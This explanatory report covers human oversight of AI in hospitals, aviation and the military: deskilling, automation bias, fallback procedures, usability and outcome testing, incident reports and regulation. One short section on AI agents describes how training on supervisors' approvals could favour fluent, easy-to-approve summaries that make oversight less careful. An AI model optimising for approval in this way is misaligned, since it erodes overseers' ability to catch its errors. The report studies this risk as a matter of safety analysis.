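The Army had a reason for preferring speed. A ballistic missile approaching at 1,500 metres a second from 60 kilometres away would arrive in 40 seconds, which may be too short for a crew of four to notice, diagnose, decide and act. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second from the same distance would take four minutes. A crew drilled to treat every track like a missile leaves most of that time unused and loses the chance to ask another unit what the aircraft is.

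The comparison does not show that the Navy's approach is safer. The missions differ, there were too few accidents to compare rates, and the crew of the *Vincennes* made the identification themselves and killed far more people. Under the Navy's 1991 manual, crews who were short of time and had received no correct reply from an aircraft also had to assume it was an enemy, which put the risk of a mistake on the people aboard.

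MCAS and the Patriot of 2003 followed rules that engineers had written and were not modern AI systems, so an expert could afterwards trace why they acted as they did. Diagnosing a failure in a machine-learning model will probably take longer, because even its developers may be unable to explain a particular score.

### Colonoscopy after three months with AI

Direct evidence of lost skill in medicine is recent. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

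After the AI was introduced, it was on some days and off others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on days it was off in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

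The study is observational, like the comparison of patients examined with AI stethoscopes, so other changes over the winter could explain the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations nearly doubled. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have withdrawn the camera faster, but the researchers had no record of withdrawal times. They adjusted for the patients' age and sex but could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

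The results on days with AI add to the doubt. An earlier trial of the same device found that it raised detection by about a fifth. If the patients and doctors had not changed, the rate with AI should have been about 34%, but it was 25.3%, below the old rate without AI. There may have been fewer adenomas to find that winter, or the doctors may have become less attentive both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues favour an effect on the doctors and call for randomised trials to test it.

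Later studies are more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
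| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. But for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from about 28% to 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

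*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a Japanese study of 53 doctors over three years. In examinations without AI, doctors with high detection rates kept improving and the others showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over such a long period for reasons unrelated to AI.

The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days of the same week, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the doctors had lost some attentiveness but kept their skill. This is only partly reassuring for a hospital planning for outages, because its staff, like the Polish doctors, will have used the system recently and will expect to use it again soon.

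### What a fallback mode requires

A fallback mode needs a safe default, meaning what happens if nobody acts. For the ward software, silence is a dangerous default, so when the server stops, each patient's score should be replaced with "not assessed" and the phones should sound an alert. Some systems have no safe default. An air-defence crew may let a missile through if it holds fire or destroy an airliner if it shoots, so commanders have to choose the default in advance for each kind of target.

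The fallback also determines how many staff the ward needs. Checking 26 patients by hand every hour takes 104 of the 180 minutes that three nurses have between them, which leaves a little over 40% for everything else. If the hospital has cut the night shift to two nurses because the software works well, the checks take 87% of their time, and the fallback is no longer workable in practice.

The procedure has to work when the computers fail. A hospital ward could print each patient's latest readings every four hours and keep paper charts that turn a pulse, a temperature and a breathing rate into a score. Someone must replace the charts when the medical rules change, and new and temporary staff have to know where to find them.

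Drills with the system off replace the practice that automation takes away. Mitchell and colleagues recommend working regularly without AI and rotating between assisted and unassisted versions of a task. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are adopting safeguards to preserve physicians' skills. On the ward, each nurse might work one shift a month without seeing scores, while a colleague elsewhere watches the warnings and steps in if the nurse misses one. This keeps patients protected while the hospital learns how many deteriorations its nurses find alone. Some drills should start without notice, because people who know a failure is coming skip the slowest step in the time budget.

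Operators need the authority to overrule the system and to declare that it has failed. If a night nurse must first reach an IT manager at home, the decision may take 40 minutes instead of five. Aircraft makers disagree about how far an operator's authority should extend. Airbus sets hard limits that keep pilots from flying the aircraft beyond what it can safely do, whereas Boeing lets pilots override its limits. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita consider both approaches effective when makers apply them consistently. Authority can also depend on the direction of the override. A hospital could let any nurse do more for a patient than the software advises, but require a second opinion before anyone does less.

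Restarting the system can also cause accidents. When the server comes back after a three-hour outage, it may score patients on readings from before the failure, since the newer ones are on paper. It may also send every delayed warning at once. Staff therefore have to enter the paper readings first, compare a few scores with what they see at the bedside, and send a test warning to every phone. One named person then tells the whole shift that the system is back. The hourly checks should continue for another hour or two in case it fails again. Hospitals should rehearse the restart too, because a drill that ends once nurses have switched to paper doesn't test it.

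### AI agents and the people who supervise them

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction. Developers cannot test every sequence of actions in advance, so they rely on a person to approve or stop the agent as it works. That person needs knowledge of the task, sustained attention and a grasp of what the agent is doing. They argue that long use of AI weakens all three, so people who oversee agents become less able to do it.

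Companies often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. A tired supervisor approves quickly, especially when the agent's summary is fluent and confident. If the company counts each approval as a success, training favours summaries that are easy to approve, and these make the next supervisor even less careful.

This loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility. Much of their evidence that skills erode comes from self-reports, studies of programmers and early research on essay writing, and the colonoscopy results show how hard it is to establish such a loss even with thousands of examinations. The automation-bias experiments provide much stronger evidence that people approve too readily, and that alone is a reason to doubt a safety plan that depends on approvals.

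Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission in the middle of a plan already under way. They also argue that better explanations won't solve the problem, because reading an explanation critically takes the same abilities that people are losing.

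Proposed remedies include planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether supervisors catch them, and recording whether review times shrink while approval rates stay the same. Either could warn a hospital early that its human check has stopped working. But such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and managers could misuse the data. Staff who expect punishment for missing a planted error may also learn to spot those errors rather than real ones.

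### When manual work is worse

Keeping people in practice has a cost if they do the job less well than the machine. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. Suppose the Polish drop is real, and doctors who are used to AI find 6 points fewer, or 30.7%, whenever it is off. If the AI is unavailable for a share d of examinations, using it still finds more adenomas overall as long as

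44.7 × (1 − d) + 30.7 × d > 36.7

which holds until the AI is down about 57% of the time. No hospital would keep such an unreliable device. On these figures, a doctor who refuses AI in order to stay sharp finds fewer adenomas than one who uses it and loses some skill.

The calculation uses averages from different countries, and not every hospital sees the benefit. A three-month trial at Zhou's own hospital found no significant gain. The calculation also treats every missed adenoma alike, which is reasonable for colonoscopy because a doctor can postpone an examination until the software works again, whereas a pilot cannot postpone a landing. If losing the system for one hour can kill hundreds of people, good average performance during the other hours doesn't make up for a crew that cannot cope without it.

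*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 121 reported favourable results for clinicians working with AI. Most of the studies measured performance on a task over a short period, so they would miss a skill that fades over five years.

Some skills may not be worth keeping. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health executive who once worried that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen to 20 years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening it.

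In his example, the old skill became less necessary because the new techniques could by then also fix the complications they caused. A hospital can likewise ask, for each manual skill, what else would protect patients if the system failed. Nurses could stop practising hourly checks by hand once a second warning system, with its own sensors, power and network, had covered the ward during several real outages.

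## Testing people and system together, before and after release

An outage drill shows a hospital how its nurses cope without the software. The hospital also needs to know how they perform with it, which testing the model alone cannot show. Joint testing measures operator and system together, including on cases where the system is wrong. For the ward system, this starts with listing possible errors on paper, then moves to trials with nurses, silent running and a staged release. It continues for as long as the ward uses the software.

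### Listing errors before anyone makes them

IEC's *Medical devices* (2020), better known as IEC 62366-1, is the international standard for finding and reducing use errors in medical devices. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes a similar process in more detail. The FDA revised it in August 2026, but the consultancy Research Collective found that the changes mostly concern definitions and paperwork.

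Both begin with the users and their surroundings, in this case a night nurse with eight patients and several alarms sounding. The maker then considers how each of the nurse's tasks could go wrong. A task is critical if doing it wrongly, or not doing it, could cause serious harm. The FDA uses severity as the test because the probability of a use error is very hard to estimate, and many errors go unforeseen until someone watches people use the device.

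| Task | Possible use error | Possible harm | Change to the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a warning | The nurse goes to bed 15 instead of bed 14 | The sick patient waits | Show the patient's name as large as the bed number |
| Enter the breathing rate | The nurse types an estimate | The model returns a low score | Add a sensor that counts breaths |
| Look up a patient who has no score | The nurse takes the blank field for a low score | Nobody checks the patient | Replace the blank with "not assessed" |

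The last column matters because the FDA prefers design changes to safeguards such as alerts, and prefers either of these to training and warnings in the manual. People forget their training, and the manual may not be at hand at 02:00.

IEC 62366-1 excludes "abnormal use" from the risks a maker must control, meaning deliberate misuse beyond any further reasonable control through the interface. The estimated breathing rate does not belong in this category, even though the nurse knows that the rules require a count, because half the ward may estimate when it is busy and a sensor would be a reasonable control. The FDA similarly treats it as a use error that the maker has to analyse when users of a blood glucose meter skip the disinfectant wipe because "that's just not how I do it".

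### What a few users can find

Early usability rounds, which the FDA calls formative evaluations, are small and informal. In a cognitive walk-through, a tester leads a nurse through a rough version of the screen and asks the nurse to think aloud. In simulated use, the nurse works alone with a mannequin while the tester watches.

If each user has a probability p of making a particular error, the chance that at least one of n users makes it is

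1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Error made by | 5 users | 15 users | 60 users | 300 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 user in 3 | 87% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 user in 10 | 41% | 79% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 user in 100 | 5% | 14% | 45% | 95% |

Five nurses are therefore enough to expose most gross faults in a design. A maker with 15 nurses usually does better to run three rounds of five than one round of 15, because the second round can show whether the fixes from the first worked. Both plans will miss most errors that only one user in 100 makes. The ward gets about 600 warnings a year at the 2.6% threshold, so an error in one warning out of 100 would happen about six times a year.

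For the final test, the FDA recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and doctors. It cites a 2003 experiment by Faulkner in which 60 people used the same software. Samples of 15 of them found 97% of the known problems on average, and never less than 90%. Those percentages count only problems that appeared among the 60 users, which is why they look better than the figures in the table. An error made by one user in 1,000 had a 6% chance of appearing among the 60.

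The formula also assumes that all users are equally likely to make an error, which the FDA says is never true in practice. Suppose one nurse in five is temporary, and half of the temporary nurses misread the "not assessed" label while permanent staff never do, so that one nurse in ten makes the error overall. A test with 15 temporary nurses would almost certainly find the error, but a test with 15 permanent nurses could not. Observers can also miss errors. If they notice only half of the misreadings, the chance of catching a one-in-ten error with 15 users falls from 79% to 54%.

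The FDA describes this kind of testing as mainly qualitative. It aims to find the part of the interface that caused an error, and a single serious error among 15 users is reason enough to investigate. If 15 nurses make no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 18%. The limit set earlier for the ward, that at most 5% of nurses may misread a warning, therefore needs a separate, larger test.

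### The final test before release

The last usability test, called validation, uses the finished design and covers every critical task. Many of the FDA's conditions keep the test from being easier than the job. The maker's employees should not take part. Participants should get the same training as real users, then wait at least an hour and sometimes days before the test, because real users will have forgotten some of their training by the time they need it. Participants should not think aloud, and nobody should help them. For the ward, the test should simulate a night shift with dim lights, a ringing phone and a second patient who wants attention.

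Observers record close calls as well as errors, and then interview every participant. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants start to flush an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. The interviews show that the options on the screen confused all three, as well as two others who happened to choose correctly. The maker redesigns the screen and tests it again. The FDA does not accept more training as a remedy unless new data show that the training works.

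A nurse can pass a usability test by correctly reading a risk score of 3% and still leave a dying patient unattended because the score is wrong. Validation covers this danger only if the maker deliberately includes cases in which the model fails.

### Nurses with right and wrong predictions

Morey, Rayo and Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, ran one of the largest experiments of this kind and published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. They describe it in an essay, AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, each of whom reviewed ten past cases from intensive care. They always saw the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. On top of these they had one of the following:

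- no help from AI
- a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care
- annotations by the AI that highlighted the relevant data
- both the prediction and the annotations

Participants rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10, and did well if they gave higher ratings to patients who turned out to be emergencies than to the others. Compared with working without AI, they did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

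A loss of more than 100% means that nurses were, on average, more concerned about other patients than about emergencies. Suppose nurses without AI give emergencies an average concern rating of 7 and other patients a 4, a gap of 3 points. A loss of 100% closes the gap, so their average ratings no longer distinguish the two groups. A loss of 120% reverses it, so they rate other patients 0.6 points higher than emergencies.

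The model did badly on cases that nurses without AI found easy. When nurses saw a misleading prediction for one of these cases, they consistently got it wrong. The researchers had some reason to expect a better result, since the nurses and the model should have been able to make up for each other's errors.

Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, and annotations alone had an effect similar to the prediction's but weaker. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that performance collapsed even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". This casts doubt on the proposal to print "breathing 26, up from 16" beside the ward's score. The printed change may still help, since a plain change in one reading differs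 from the annotations in the study, but the hospital has to test it with wrong scores before relying on it.

Morey and colleagues think the participants were not being lazy or knowingly leaving the decision to the AI. Their further analyses suggest that nurses could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones, and that the prediction changed how they thought about the patient. The experiment fits this explanation better than Skitka's flight simulator experiment does, because participants already had the contrary evidence on the screen. It does not settle the question, since they may not have studied that evidence.

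The pattern in these results is more useful to the ward than the percentages because the study had several limits. Most participants were undergraduates, and although the analysis accounted for clinical experience, 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how experienced staff would respond. Participants also couldn't examine the patient at the bedside. Finally, a rating of concern is different from a decision, since a nurse who rates a patient 4 instead of 7 might still call the doctor.

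### How an average hides the danger

Take the middle of each range, a gain of 60% when the AI is right and a loss of 108% when it is badly wrong. If it is badly wrong in a share w of cases, and right in the rest, the average change in performance is

60 × (1 − w) − 108 × w

If the AI is badly wrong in 5% of cases, the average is a gain of about 52%. A supplier could report this figure truthfully, and the hospital would have no way of knowing that its nurses now do worse than if they had guessed for 50 of every 1,000 patients. The average stays positive until the AI is badly wrong in about 36% of cases. Many real predictions are neither very good nor very bad, so the true curve is less simple, but the arithmetic works the same way.

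Morey and colleagues want results reported separately for strong, mediocre and poor AI performance. Testers have to seek out the poor cases, because if the model is wrong in 5% of cases and each nurse reviews ten at random, about 60% of the nurses will never see a wrong prediction.

Filling the test with wrong predictions can make nurses warier than they would be on the ward. One remedy is to keep errors as rare as they will be on the ward and make the test longer. At an error rate of 5%, a nurse needs 100 cases to see five wrong predictions, which takes five hours at three minutes per case. A hospital could spread this over several weeks. If it has time only for a short test with many errors, it should treat the share of wrong advice that nurses accept in the test as a minimum for what they will accept on the ward.

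Cost is probably the main reason such tests are rare. Most of the Ohio State group's earlier tests had only 20 to 30 participants. Such tests are even rarer for newer tools. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a scoping review, found 13 reports that met its criteria, and only two evaluated nurses and AI in live work.

Morey and colleagues also warn against only correcting the faults that tests reveal, since every test misses some. They would put more effort into helping people notice and recover from failures that nobody predicted.

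### Silent running

Up to this point the model has run only on old records and made-up cases. In silent running, the hospital connects it to live data but hides its scores from the staff treating the patients. *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* describes research that recommends on-site trial deployments before a hospital signs a contract, because a mismatch between the software and the local systems can itself be a hazard.

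The ward admits about 100 patients a week, so at the 2.6% threshold the system should produce 11 or 12 warnings a week. If it produces 25 a week for a month while running silently, the hospital knows that the threshold or the data are wrong before nurses receive any warnings. Misses take longer to measure. Testing against a limit of 1 miss in 100 requires 300 deteriorations, which would take five weeks to observe across thirty wards running the system silently.

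During silent running, nobody acts on the scores, so the warnings cannot distort the data that the hospital uses to check them. The hospital loses this advantage on the day of release. The drawback of silent running is that the software may flag a patient whom nobody else is worried about, so the hospital has to decide in advance who may look at the scores and when. One workable arrangement is for technicians to watch for broken data as it happens and for doctors to review the scores after the patients have gone home.

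A model can pass this stage and still not help anyone. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of warning tools, summarises a 2013 randomised trial by Bailey and colleagues with 19,116 ward patients in one American hospital. Warnings were highly specific for death and transfer to intensive care. The hospital sent them to the nurse manager in real time for one group of patients, but flagged patients in that group died or went to intensive care about as often as flagged patients in the other group. The predictions were sound, but something was missing between the warning and the patient's care. The nurse manager may not have passed the warnings on, or staff may already have known about those patients.

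### Staged release and what happens to patients

A hospital with 30 wards should introduce the system in stages. It can begin with one ward on weekdays, when more staff are around to notice problems, and then add the other wards in random order. Until the last ward joins, those still waiting serve as a comparison. The order should be random because if the most enthusiastic wards went first, a good result might be due to their nurses rather than the system.

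The CONCERN early-warning trial used this kind of random assignment. According to its protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, the researchers randomised clusters of patients rather than individuals, at two sites over a year. Randomising clusters suits software for nurses, because they cannot forget what they learned from one patient's score when they treat another patient without one. The outcomes were deaths in hospital, length of stay, cardiac arrests, unexpected transfers to intensive care and readmissions within 30 days.

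Some of these outcomes are hard to interpret. The researchers hoped for fewer unexpected transfers to intensive care, but a warning system that works might cause more of them, because nurses find sick patients while intensive care can still help. Evaluators therefore have to consider transfers and deaths together.

CONCERN also uses an unusual signal, the way nurses keep their records, because a worried nurse measures and writes more often. Its score can therefore reflect a suspicion that the nurse may not have voiced. If nurses came to rely on the score and watched their patients less closely, the model would lose its source of information, and a test on old records could not reveal that.

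Outcome trials have to be large. By the earlier estimate, late responses kill about one patient a year on each ward. Suppose 15 wards get the software, 15 do not, and the software halves these deaths. After a year, there would be 7 or 8 such deaths on the wards with the software and 15 on the others. Chance could easily produce that difference, and it would be hard to detect among all the deaths from other causes.

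*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the Swedish mammography trial, which was large enough to answer some questions. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI support. The software gave each image a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and it marked suspicious areas for them. The trial therefore compared two ways of organising the work, including the radiologists' part in it.

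Its main measure was interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next. Some grew after the screening, but readers missed others, so interval cancers are a good measure of silent failures. HealthDay (2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

That is 12% lower, but it amounts to about 82 cancers against 93, and in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel describes the reduction as not significant. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not appreciably worse, and it did. Screening with AI also caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

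This is much stronger evidence than a test of the software alone could give. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* notes that it comes from one country and one AI product, and advises against applying it to a new screening programme without local checks.

### Before and after in Somalia

Armed forces do not randomise strikes, so outsiders have to compare what happened before and after a system was introduced. Shabibi (2026) made this comparison for Airwars in *Maven's dawn*. US forces introduced Maven's image-recognition software at an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi concludes that civilian harm increased after US forces began using AI in targeting there, and finds no evidence that the software reduced it.

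The comparison cannot show that Maven caused the increase, because US policy on strikes in Somalia changed in the same period. Suppose that 2 of 20 strikes a year harm civilians. Then commanders receive both the software and wider permission to strike, and 8 of 60 strikes a year harm civilians. Those 8 strikes are a third fewer than there would have been without the software if the new policy alone would have led to 12, but twice as many if it would have led to 4.

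It would be better to compare strikes that used the software with similar ones that did not. But Shabibi notes that the number of strikes Maven aided in Iraq and Syria, where it arrived in the same month, is still classified. The Pentagon can therefore find out much more easily than Airwars whether the software protects civilians. The study still weakens any claim that a benefit has already been shown.

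Testing the software alone would not be enough, as an incident Shabibi recounts shows. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, a test of detection would still have counted the event as a success, because Maven correctly detected a vehicle.

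### Monitoring after release

Under IEC 62366-1, a manufacturer that has followed the standard's whole process may presume that the device's usability is acceptable for safety, unless there is objective evidence to the contrary. Such evidence can come from use after release only if someone collects it. *NAIL-G*, a framework for nurses' use of AI, suggests tracking the number of near-miss reports per quarter, the time taken to deal with them, and the share of AI recommendations that staff have checked independently.

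A near miss is an error that somebody caught before it did harm, for example when a nurse notices that a warning belongs to another patient. Near misses are far more common than injuries and so give earlier notice of a fault. Another useful record is the override, where an operator rejects the system's advice. Neither count explains itself:

| Change in the count | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation | How to tell them apart |
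|---|---|---|---|
| More near-miss reports | Staff have become more willing to report | Errors have become more common | Search a random sample of records for unreported near misses |
| Fewer overrides | The model has improved | Nurses have stopped checking | Have doctors review a sample of the advice that nurses accepted |
| More overrides | Nurses are catching bad advice | Nurses are rejecting good advice | Follow up the patients whose warnings nurses dismissed |

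Before release, the hospital should decide what results would lead it to switch the system off and who may give the order. Otherwise, staff are likely to argue after each bad month about whether the results were bad enough.

Updates are the hardest part of monitoring because a model can change while its interface stays the same. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026) gives the example of software that detects bowel lesions. If the maker improves the algorithm without changing the interface, users, training or labelling, its submission needs only a conclusion and a short summary on human factors. Agency staff stressed that this rule covers what a maker submits to the FDA, not how much it should test.

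In the Ohio State experiment, the screen layout was the same for good and bad predictions, but performance ranged from much better to much worse than without AI. An update that moves the model's errors to a different kind of patient can therefore mislead nurses who had learned where the old version was weak, even if the screen stays the same. After each substantial update, the hospital should repeat a short test of nurses and the model together, using cases where the old and new versions disagree.

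An update can change how well mammography software detects cancer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of the product from the Swedish trial. The newer one gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the older one, which the trial used, to 87.1%. The versions did not differ on interval cancers, with about 45% getting the highest score from each. A clinic that installs the update is no longer using the software that the trial tested, even though the update looks like an improvement. If the new version also gave the highest score to more healthy women, a second radiologist would have to read more images.

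### Injuries during sinus surgery

Hospitals and manufacturers also report malfunctions and injuries to the FDA, and these reports can point to a danger that no test has found, but they are a poor way to measure it. In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* examined the TruDi Navigation System, which helps surgeons track their instruments inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system.

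The FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the system's roughly three years on the market before that. Since then it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports, most of which allege that the system showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, and both have sued. One of the lawsuits alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations.

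Acclarent denies the allegations. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, told Reuters that there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between TruDi, its AI and the alleged injuries. In Integra's view, the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong.

The company is right on the narrow point about the reports. They rose from eight in three years to 100 in about four, a ninefold rise per year. But they don't include a count of the operations that went well, so they can't show whether the rate per operation changed. It stayed the same if surgeons did nine times as many operations with the system, and rose more than fourfold if they did twice as many. The FDA also warns that reports often lack detail, that several can describe the same event, and that they cannot establish blame on their own. Publicity about AI may also have prompted some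 surgeons to report problems they would once have ignored.

None of this shows that the AI is safe. A surgeon may not realise that the display was off by a few millimetres, and if everyone attributes an injury to difficult anatomy, nobody files a report about the software. The same data could come from a harmless product that became popular or from a dangerous one whose failures mostly went unreported.

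Makers and users can also disagree about what a report describes. Reuters found at least 16 reports that AI-assisted heart monitors from Medtronic had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to data display problems and told the FDA that some were due to "user confusion". If so, the algorithm worked in those cases but the device still failed its users, and usability testing is meant to catch such failures.

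A hospital can avoid much of this uncertainty by recording every use, including the uneventful ones. For each warning or operation, the log should include the software version, the data the system received, what it displayed, what the operator did and what happened to the patient. With such a log for TruDi, investigators could compare injuries per operation before and after the software changed, and check where the screen had shown the instrument in each disputed case.

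## Who is obliged to meet which requirement

Few hospitals or armed forces will keep such a log, meet the reliability targets, or run the interface tests and data checks unless a law, a contract or a superior requires it. The EU's AI Act, US law on medical devices, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons cover some of these requirements. They differ in what reliability someone must show, what the interface must do, who is responsible for data and connections, and who checks compliance.

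### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which makes a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The Act's main requirements apply to high-risk systems. The ward's warning system would probably be high-risk, because EU law generally treats software that informs diagnosis or treatment as a medical device that an outside body must assess. The Act separately lists software that sorts emergency patients by urgency as a high-risk use.

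These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. A system already on sale by then is largely exempt until its maker changes the design significantly, though special rules apply to public authorities.

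Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness but sets no figure. The maker chooses the measures and, under Article 13, states the results in the instructions. The instructions must also cover known circumstances that can affect accuracy and, where appropriate, the input data the system needs. For the ward, they should include the miss rate at the recommended threshold and a warning that a drug that slows the pulse can lower the score. A hospital can compare those figures with its own target of 1 miss in 100, but the Act does not require the system to meet that target.

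Makers also have to ensure that the system is as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those from its connections to people and other systems. Article 15 mentions backup plans only as one way to do this. The hospital itself still has to work out whether three nurses can check 26 patients by hand.

The interface falls mainly under Article 14. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the maker must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop it "in a safe state". On the ward, a stop button that only silenced the phones would fail that last requirement, because nurses could think the silence meant that no patient needed help.

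Article 14 also requires the maker to enable operators to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard, given that Skitka's participants made about as many errors even when told to verify every instruction. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that awareness does not adequately address causes in the design and the setting. The requirement is also hard to enforce, because an inspector can check whether the manual mentions automation bias but not whether a nurse remembers it during a night shift. A limit on the share of wrong scores that nurses accept in a simulation would be easier to check.

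Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets out the hospital's duties. The hospital must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and suspend use and report if it has reason to think the system poses a risk. It must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* contrasts this duty with the maker's duty to design the controls. The hospital is responsible for the relevance of the input data only as far as it controls them.

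A hospital must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It should keep them longer if it wants to detect drift on a single ward, because too few patients deteriorate there in six months.

An outside body checks AI in higher-risk medical devices before sale. For most of the uses on the Act's separate list, the maker assesses its own system, and national authorities can investigate later. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. An image-recognition program that is high-risk in a hospital could therefore be exempt when used only for military targeting.

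### When medical software escapes device rules

In the United States, the first issue is whether the FDA regulates the software at all. As the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) page explains, a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, removed some decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring equipment.
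- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
- It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The fourth condition determines who protects the patient. If a program recommends an antibiotic and shows the guideline, allergy and kidney test result it used, a doctor can retrace the steps and catch a mistake. Nobody can retrace a 12% risk calculated from thousands of learned values, so the patient depends on the software itself, and someone has to examine it before use.

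The condition is weak because it depends on what the maker intends. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reproduces the wording, under which software qualifies if its purpose is to enable the review, whether or not clinicians carry one out. Participants in the Ohio State experiment could see the vital signs and laboratory results but still followed misleading predictions. Having the information needed for a review is therefore poor evidence that the review will catch errors.

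The ward system would probably fail the test and count as a device. It analyses repeated readings from a finger clip, and its warnings call for a quick response. Time-critical use can bring even lower-risk software under FDA oversight, according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. A nurse with only minutes to act has little chance to review how the model reached its score.

On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these conditions. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had said the old version added conditions the law did not contain. The main relaxation is for software that gives a single recommendation. In the 2022 guidance the FDA expected a list of options, but it now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules for such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

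That change may do little harm in itself, since the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment followed wrong advice more often when it came as a list than as a single diagnosis. The wider exemption matters more, because exempt software does not have to meet the FDA's requirements before or after sale (Haynes Boone, *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026). The FDA does not examine the software's accuracy or test its screen, and the hospital may be the only organisation that checks either.

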